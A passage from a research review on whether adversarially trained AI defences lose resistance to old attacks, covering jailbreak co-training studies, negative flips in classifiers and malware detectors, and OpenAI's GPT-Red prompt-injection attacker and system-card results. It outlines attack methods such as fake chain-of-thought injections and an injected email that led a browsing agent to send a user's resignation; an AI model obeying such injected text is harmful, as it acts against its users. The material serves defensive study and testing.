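Other jailbreak defences differ in which attacks they keep. According to Zhang and colleagues, Lifelong Safety Alignment accumulates jailbreaks over successive rounds. This should work as a form of replay. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGIC as training one attacker and one defender as separate models. The defender's training therefore depends heavily on what that one attacker writes.

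When Zhang and colleagues tested published models from both projects on their own tasks, attacks succeeded 2.36% of the time against one Lifelong Safety Alignment model and 18.62% of the time against the MAGIC model. But without an attack, the first completed only 7.64% of tasks and the second 25.48%. Their developers had trained them for conversation, and an attacker can do little with a model that can barely use the tools. These figures don't measure how well either model still resists the jailbreaks it trained on.

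### When the attacker narrows

A method without an archive relies on the current attacker to keep testing old defences. This works only if the attacks stay varied, and reinforcement learning tends to make them less varied. If one kind of attack succeeds more often than the rest, it earns more reward, and the attacker produces more of it.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this in three runs of 12 rounds. Twice in each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and trained on the results. Its reward depended only on whether the attacks succeeded. The defender then trained to refuse a selection of the attacks that had worked.

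To measure variety, Tava converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. For a given request b, let d_b(u) be the average distance between the embeddings of the attacks written for it after u updates of the attacker. Attack diversity retention is then

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)} .$$

A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that variety.

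| Attack diversity retention | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| After 8 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| After 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| After 12 rounds, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The last row adjusts for attack length, because longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings and the attacks grew longer during training. The attacker became more effective against the original defender even as its attacks narrowed. Its first attempt at a request succeeded at most 4% of the time before training and 58% to 85% of the time after 12 rounds.

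The mix of successful attacks changed as well. Early in training, 53.2% of them asked for the harmful content in another format, such as a translation or a list, and 14.4% presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. By the end, the share using another format had fallen to 15.7%, and the share using fiction or hypotheticals had risen to 63.2%. An automatic comparison of embeddings assigned these labels, so they are approximate.

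The defender trained on at most 64 successful attacks per round. If the program picked them at random, about 34 would have been format changes early in training and about 10 at the end. Disguised wording, such as encoding or deliberate misspelling, made up 0.1% of successful attacks late in training, so it would have appeared about once in 16 rounds. Meanwhile, the defender's weights kept changing in response to the common attacks. In the image experiments, defences disappeared under these same conditions.

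Tava did not test whether the defender lost its resistance to the neglected attacks. The experiment had no version with a fixed defender, so it is unclear whether co-training caused the narrowing or whether any attacker rewarded only for success would have narrowed its attacks. Tava stopped training after seeing that variety had fallen below the chosen threshold in all three runs, which may make the final figures look more decisive than they are.

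Other studies that seem to contradict this result measured different things. Liu and colleagues found that attacks were 21.8% more varied when the attacker and defender trained together than when the attacker trained against a fixed defender. Co-training may therefore slow the narrowing of attacks without preventing it.

Wang and colleagues found that variety increased throughout ARLAS training, but they measured it by pooling the attacks of all attackers saved so far. Suppose one attacker repeats a single attack, its successor repeats another, and the distance between the two attacks is 0.4. The average distance in the pool is then 0.2, even though neither attacker varies its attacks. Pooling makes sense for ARLAS because its agent trains against all the saved attackers. An agent that faced only the newest attacker would see much less variety.

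Pahwa and colleagues tried to preserve variety among the current attackers. In their main experiment, attackers edit software so that it does a required job but hides a known type of security flaw, and defenders review the edits. Each side has four models. Every 50 rounds, the program replaces the weakest model on each side with an altered copy of a survivor or a blend of two survivors. It judges each model partly by its results and partly by how much it differs from its nearest neighbour.

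Without this selection, the attackers used an average of 3.2 of six ways of varying an edit, compared with 5.4 with it. Training collapsed into a trivial or repetitive strategy in 5 of 12 runs, compared with 1 of 12 with selection. The defenders' accuracy on unfamiliar software fell only from 64.8% to 63.6%, on a test where guessing would score 50%.

### Telling a cycle from noise

An attacker's success usually rises and falls over many rounds, but a rise doesn't necessarily mean that an old attack is working again. Pahwa and colleagues published enough detail to show why.

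They plotted how often the current attackers' flawed edits got past the current defenders, using 100 edits at each point. The rate averaged 14% and showed no overall trend over 1,000 training steps. With 100 edits and a true rate of 14%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, so readings of 8% at one point and 20% at another could come from a rate that never changed.

A flat curve can also occur when both sides are improving. The attackers' success against the original defenders rose from 19% to 37%, and the defenders' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%. These gains cancelled out in the contest between the two sides, as Cliff and Miller had warned for simulated evolution.

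A cross-play matrix avoids that problem but can mislead in another way. Two defenders "cross" when each does better than the other against at least one attacker. Crossing is a possible sign of cycling, because it would happen if the later defender had gained one defence and lost another. Pahwa and colleagues' matrix has 15 pairs of defenders, and they calculated that noise alone would make about 14 of them cross, so they did not use the number of crossing pairs as evidence.

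A simple calculation shows why the number is so high. If two equally good defenders face six attackers, and chance decides which does better against each one, the probability that the same defender does better all six times is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, ignoring ties. The other 97% of such pairs cross, meaning that each defender does better against at least one attacker.

Single entries in this matrix need the same caution, because each rests on 120 attempts. If an old attacker succeeded 5% of the time against one defender and 12% against a later one, the difference would be about twice its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 15 pairs of defenders and six attackers, there are 90 such comparisons, and four or five would reach that threshold by chance even if all the defenders were identical. To establish regression, a developer should choose the comparison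 in advance or repeat it with new attempts, and preferably with new training runs. Establishing cycling would require the same attack to fail, succeed and fail again, with each change larger than the margin of error.

Pahwa and colleagues also tested whether the two sides were responding to each other. They measured how much one side's strategy helped predict the other side's next strategy, beyond what the other side's own history could predict. They then repeated the measurement after shifting one record in time by a random amount, which preserves the ups and downs within each record but breaks any link between them. The real records scored 0.24 and the shifted ones averaged 0.03, so the link was unlikely to be chance. It could still reflect a trend that affected both sides, and a response would not necessarily be a return to an earlier strategy.

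Their smaller experiment on jailbreaks is the clearest test of old attacks. The defender is a guard that screens prompts before another model answers them. They tested the final guard against attackers saved at different points in training.

| Attacker saved | Success against the final guard |
|---|---|
| After 25% of training | 5.1% |
| After 50% of training | 6.4% |
| At the end of training | 9.3% |

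The oldest attacker did worst, but if the training were cycling, we would expect some older attacker to do better than the newest. Pahwa and colleagues conclude that the guard does not forget old tactics while learning new ones. The guards had trained only against the current group of four attackers, so they can evidently avoid forgetting without an archive of earlier ones. Keeping the attackers varied may have helped, or the newer attacks may have been similar enough to the old ones to train the same defences.

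The test included only two old attackers, so a renewed weakness to attacks from another stage could have gone unnoticed. The saved attackers also could not adapt to the final guard, whereas in Go, more training restored the original attacker's high win rate.

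## Deployed models: do old attacks return after an update?

Anyone who updates a deployed model needs to know which inputs the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. An average score does not show this, because if accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the new version may have fixed two mistakes in every hundred inputs and added none, or it may have fixed seven and added five.

### Negative flips

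An input that the old model classified correctly and the new one misclassifies is a negative flip. The reverse is a positive flip. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. In a robustness negative flip, the attack finds no adversarial example for an input against the old model but does find one against the new model. Over m test inputs, the rate is

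$$\mathrm{RNF}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x'_j)=y_j \ \text{ and } \ \hat y_{\text{new}}(x''_j)\neq y_j\big].$$

Here x′ⱼ and x″ⱼ are the versions of input j that the attack built against the old and new models, respectively, and ŷ is a model's answer. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The attack runs afresh against each model, so the measure does not depend on stored examples.

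In an invented case, a developer attacks both versions of a classifier on the same 100 images.

| Invented case | New model resists | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model resisted | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Old model failed | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Robust accuracy rises from 60% to 63%, yet six images that were safe before the update are now open to attack.

Angioni and colleagues found the same pattern in seven published CIFAR-10 networks built to resist ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. They attacked each network on 2,000 test images and compared every pair. Even when the replacement was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of images were robustness negative flips, meaning that the old network resisted the attack on them but the new one did not. In one pair, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65% while 6.30% of the images became attackable,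 so another 7.20% must have become safe.

These flips are not evidence of forgetting, because different groups trained the seven networks with different designs, and any two separately trained networks will fail on somewhat different images. The measure also counts every input that the old model withstood, whether or not anyone had trained it to. A developer choosing a remedy should care why an input flipped, even if someone who relied on the old model may not.

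### Training an update to keep old successes

An earlier method, positive-congruent training (PCT), penalises a new model when its outputs differ from the old model's, with extra weight on inputs that the old model got right. It ignores attacks. Angioni and colleagues adapted it into robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), which starts from the new, more robust network and fine-tunes it on adversarial examples x′ with the loss

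$$\gamma\,L\big(y,f(x')\big)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{src}}(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x')=y\big]\,D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{old}}(x')\big).$$

D is half the squared distance between two networks' logits, and the three weights add up to 1. The first term rewards correct answers. The second keeps the network close to its starting point, f_src, so that it retains the update's improvements. The third pulls it towards the old network, but only on examples that the old network classified correctly.

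Angioni and colleagues also proved that a constraint against negative flips does not slow learning in the long run. With n training examples, the gap to the best model that satisfies the constraint still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem does not determine how many flips will remain after a real training run.

The method was tested on pairs of old and new networks in which the new network performed better both with and without an attack, using the ten such pairs with the most robustness flips. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, compared with replacing the old network with the new one without using the method.

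| Method | Error, no attack | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| PCT on adversarial examples | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| RCAT | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

PCT restored ordinary accuracy but severely reduced robustness. RCAT avoided that loss, but it hardly reduced the robustness flips it was designed to prevent. Flips averaged 4.93% when the old model was simply replaced, and RCAT lowered that average by 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than four of the 2,000 images. In three of the ten updates, RCAT increased the number of flips.

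### Malware detectors

Malware detectors need constant updates and face real attackers. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated detectors on successive three-month batches of apps. They then counted the malware that each previous version had caught but the new one missed.

Training only on the newest batch of one dataset let an average of 3.17% of malware samples slip past in this way after an update. Retraining on all the accumulated data lowered the figure to 1.16%, but this becomes impractical as the data grow. Replaying a small store of 200 apps lowered it only to 2.76%. With the PCT penalty, the rate was 1.05%, and the share of malware detected stayed almost the same (83.68%, compared with 84.00%). A simpler linear detector had rates above 6% without the penalty.

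On a second dataset, the penalty cut the flips from 2.92% to 1.75%, but detection fell from 84.89% to 81.30%. As with image classifiers, a detector that still classifies old samples correctly is of little use if it fails to learn new threats.

Ghiani and colleagues also show that if the previous version was the best so far on some older data, forgetting (the accuracy lost in the update) equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. A detector can therefore show no forgetting on average and still miss malware that it used to catch.

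An attacker could exploit this by bringing back old malware after an update. *MADAR* (2025) calls this a "retrograde malware attack", but it describes a threat, not an observed campaign. Exact copies would often fail because antivirus products also keep signatures of known files. Slightly modified copies can get past the signatures, leaving only the learned detector to stop them.

### Old jailbreaks on newer chatbots

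*Robustness Over Time*, a study that Liu, Cong and colleagues published in 2023 and later extended, ran the same three jailbreak methods against successive versions of several language models. GPTFuzz alters human-written jailbreak templates. PAIR and TAP use a language model to write a prompt and revise it after seeing the target's answer. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4 come closest to showing the return of an old attack.

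| Share refused by GPT-4 | June 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 20.6% | 33.8% | 53.7% | 13.7% |
| PAIR | 50.0% | 55.0% | 68.1% | 63.4% |
| TAP | 62.5% | 69.4% | 78.7% | 71.9% |
| Harmful questions with no jailbreak | 53.7% | 91.2% | 85.0% | 69.4% |

Refusals of GPTFuzz prompts rose over three versions and then fell below their starting level. The fall was 40 points, while repeated runs varied by less than 3 points. GPT-3.5's refusals of GPTFuzz prompts also rose, from 14.4% to 56.2%, and then fell to 25.0%. But across three versions of GPT-4o, refusals rose under all three methods.

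In the last row of the table, the April version of GPT-4 also refused fewer harmful questions that contained no jailbreak, so it had probably become more likely to answer in general. Liu and colleagues could not see how OpenAI had trained any of the versions, and the January version's resistance may have been a by-product of other training. If so, losing it made the model less safe but was not regression in the strict sense.

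### GPT-Red: one attacker, many defenders

OpenAI has since published much more about its own adversarial training. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. A training episode runs as follows:

1. The program picks a task, one of many defending models, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
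2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it, as often as its budget allows.
3. The attacker submits a final version. If it breaks the rules, for instance by altering something that a real attacker could not reach, it earns nothing.
4. The defender resumes its task with the injection in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task. Both models then learn from the result.

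In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers nearly always did better against every defender, including the early ones. The attacker had kept its ability to beat old opponents, unlike the retrained Go attacker that did worse against an older KataGo network.

The same matrix could show whether the defender had kept its old defences, but Wallace and colleagues discuss only the attacker's side. They report that early attackers performed poorly. This could be because the defenders had kept their old defences, or because the early attackers were too weak to beat any defender.

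During training, the attacker's success rate against a given defender repeatedly rose and fell. It fell each time the defender learned to stop one strategy, and the attacker then moved on to another. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early and more elaborate tricks only later, which looks more like an arms race than a cycle. But Wallace and colleagues judged this by reading the attacks and did not measure whether discarded strategies came back.

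Preliminary runs with a single defender often went wrong because the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths gave it an incentive to look for each one's weaknesses. In a run against nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one model did not always work against the other eight. CoER's attacker likewise improved when it faced a range of defenders.

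For the full run, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker against a collection of its models up to and including GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the finished attacker beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also tricked a real vending machine agent in OpenAI's office into selling an expensive item for 50 cents. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026.

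### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

One of GPT-Red's predecessors discovered the "fake chain-of-thought" attack, in which injected text imitates the defending model's private reasoning. When the attack works, the model treats the text as its own earlier reasoning and acts on it. OpenAI reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's success rate fell with every release. Only 0.05% of its direct injections, which are placed in the user's own message, worked against Sol.

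Indirect injections, which are hidden in material that an agent reads while working, succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 3.77% against Sol and, for the two smaller models, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on task types and strong attacks that they had kept out of its training, it resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks.

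OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety test report that accompanies the models, gives the share of known prompt injections that each release resisted. The tests cover connectors, which link a model to services such as email and calendars, and function calling, which lets it operate other software. These results come closest to a row of a cross-play matrix.

| Known injections resisted | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
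|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Through search and function calling | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | not given | 91.0% |

Neither row shows a decline. Sol failed almost none of the connector tests, which nearly rules out regression there, because the negative flip rate cannot exceed the new model's total failure rate. For search and function calling, Sol still failed 9% of the tests. Some of those failures may be on attacks that GPT-5.4 had resisted, but the averages don't show how many.

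OpenAI has not published results for every old attack against every later release. Wallace and colleagues collected stored attacks from earlier attackers into five test sets, including one for fake chains of thought and one for fake system messages, but they report results on these sets only for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6. If OpenAI added a defence in a release between these two, lost it in the next and regained it by GPT-5.6, the results would not show the loss.

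GPT-5.1 had no training against attackers like GPT-Red, so comparing it with GPT-5.6 shows how much the new training added. To find out whether the defence against fake chains of thought lasts, OpenAI would have to test models trained after GPT-5.6, once other attacks have taken priority.

A third gap is that the published scores don't cover a retrained attacker. GPT-Red can revise its text while it probes a model, but its training ended before GPT-5.6 was trained on its attacks. Further training might make it effective again, as it did for the original attacker in Go.

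### The patch loop for ChatGPT Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, in which an agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a loop for repairing the agent. An attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacking model uses the agent's reasoning to improve the injection. In one case, the attacking model planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks found and releases the new version. OpenAI also adds techniques copied from outside attackers to the same loop.

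The training prioritizes attacks that the agent currently fails to resist. This fixes known weaknesses efficiently, but it risks the kind of forgetting seen in image classifiers. The size of the risk depends on how often the attacker still produces old kinds of injection, which OpenAI does not report. Some repairs are made outside the model, in monitoring software and in the instructions the model receives. Like KataGo's passing rule, these repairs remain in place after later training.

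OpenAI does not say whether it reruns old attacks on each new version of Atlas. Wallace and colleagues describe test sets which show that by July 2026 the company was keeping some attacks from past runs as tests, at least for direct injections. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, repairs the weakness and tests again. That test shows whether the repair worked at the time. To catch a regression, OpenAI would have to repeat the test after every later update, and the card does not mention whether it does.

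### Scores that fell from one release to the next

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also reports that the share of acceptable answers to difficult prompts fell significantly in two categories.

| Acceptable answers | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 84.4% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Sexual content | 93.2% | 94.0% | 85.7% | 80.6% |

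OpenAI used McNemar's test on the prompts where the last two models differed, to check whether negative flips outnumbered positive ones by more than chance would explain. This detects only a net loss, so the test would show no difference if 30 prompts got worse and 30 others got better.

The scores for gore go down, up and down again, as they would in a cycle. But the prompts come from difficult conversations with users rather than from an attacker adapting to each release, and OpenAI does not link the changes to training against any particular attack. The model also did worse than its predecessor on jailbreaks, a result OpenAI calls "directional" because it was still changing the test.

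Another decline came from the test itself. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports a score of 86.8% on hateful content, down from 94.3% for the previous model. The company found that the low score was caused by requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

Anthropic has addressed some declines in model behaviour through changes outside the model's weights. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that the models responded worse to some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changing the standing instructions they receive on Anthropic's website largely fixed the problem. The Mythos 5.1 card reports somewhat more undesirable responses to single harmful requests than from recent Claude models, and the website's instructions again helped. Customers who use such a model without those instructions may still get the weaker behaviour. A score for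 the complete product can therefore stay level while the model gets worse, or rise because of a new filter while the model is no better.

Prompt injection scores have more often improved. The Decoder reports that on a test from the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Google's figures are harder to compare because, according to VentureBeat, the model card for Gemini 3 described gains over earlier models without giving absolute attack success rates.

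Even where both numbers exist, they may not be comparable. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card, the blogger thezvi complains that changes in method make many of the card's measurements incompatible with those in earlier cards. OpenAI itself warns of this. It also tests recent snapshots of older models, so the "GPT-5.5" in a new card may differ slightly from the version it first released.

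### Building a regression test suite

A developer can avoid most of these ambiguities by keeping a fixed set of old attacks and running both the old and new versions on it with the same grader and safeguards. For each kind of attack, the report should list which attacks started working after the update and which stopped. It should also include a run without the outer safeguards, because a filter can hide a change in the model.

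Returning attacks are harder to count in language models because the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time against both the old and new versions. If the developer tries it once on each, there is a 25% chance that it will fail on the old version and succeed on the new one, although nothing has changed. To estimate how often this happens by chance, the developer can run the same attacks twice on the old version and count those that fail the first time and succeed the second. Only a higher count between the old and new versions suggests regression.

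Developers should also add the attacks that beat each new release to the test set, while keeping the old ones. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, draws on more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Attacks collected from an old, weak model will therefore often fail against a stronger successor, and a test set containing only those attacks may not reveal that an update has removed a defence the developer added after collecting them.
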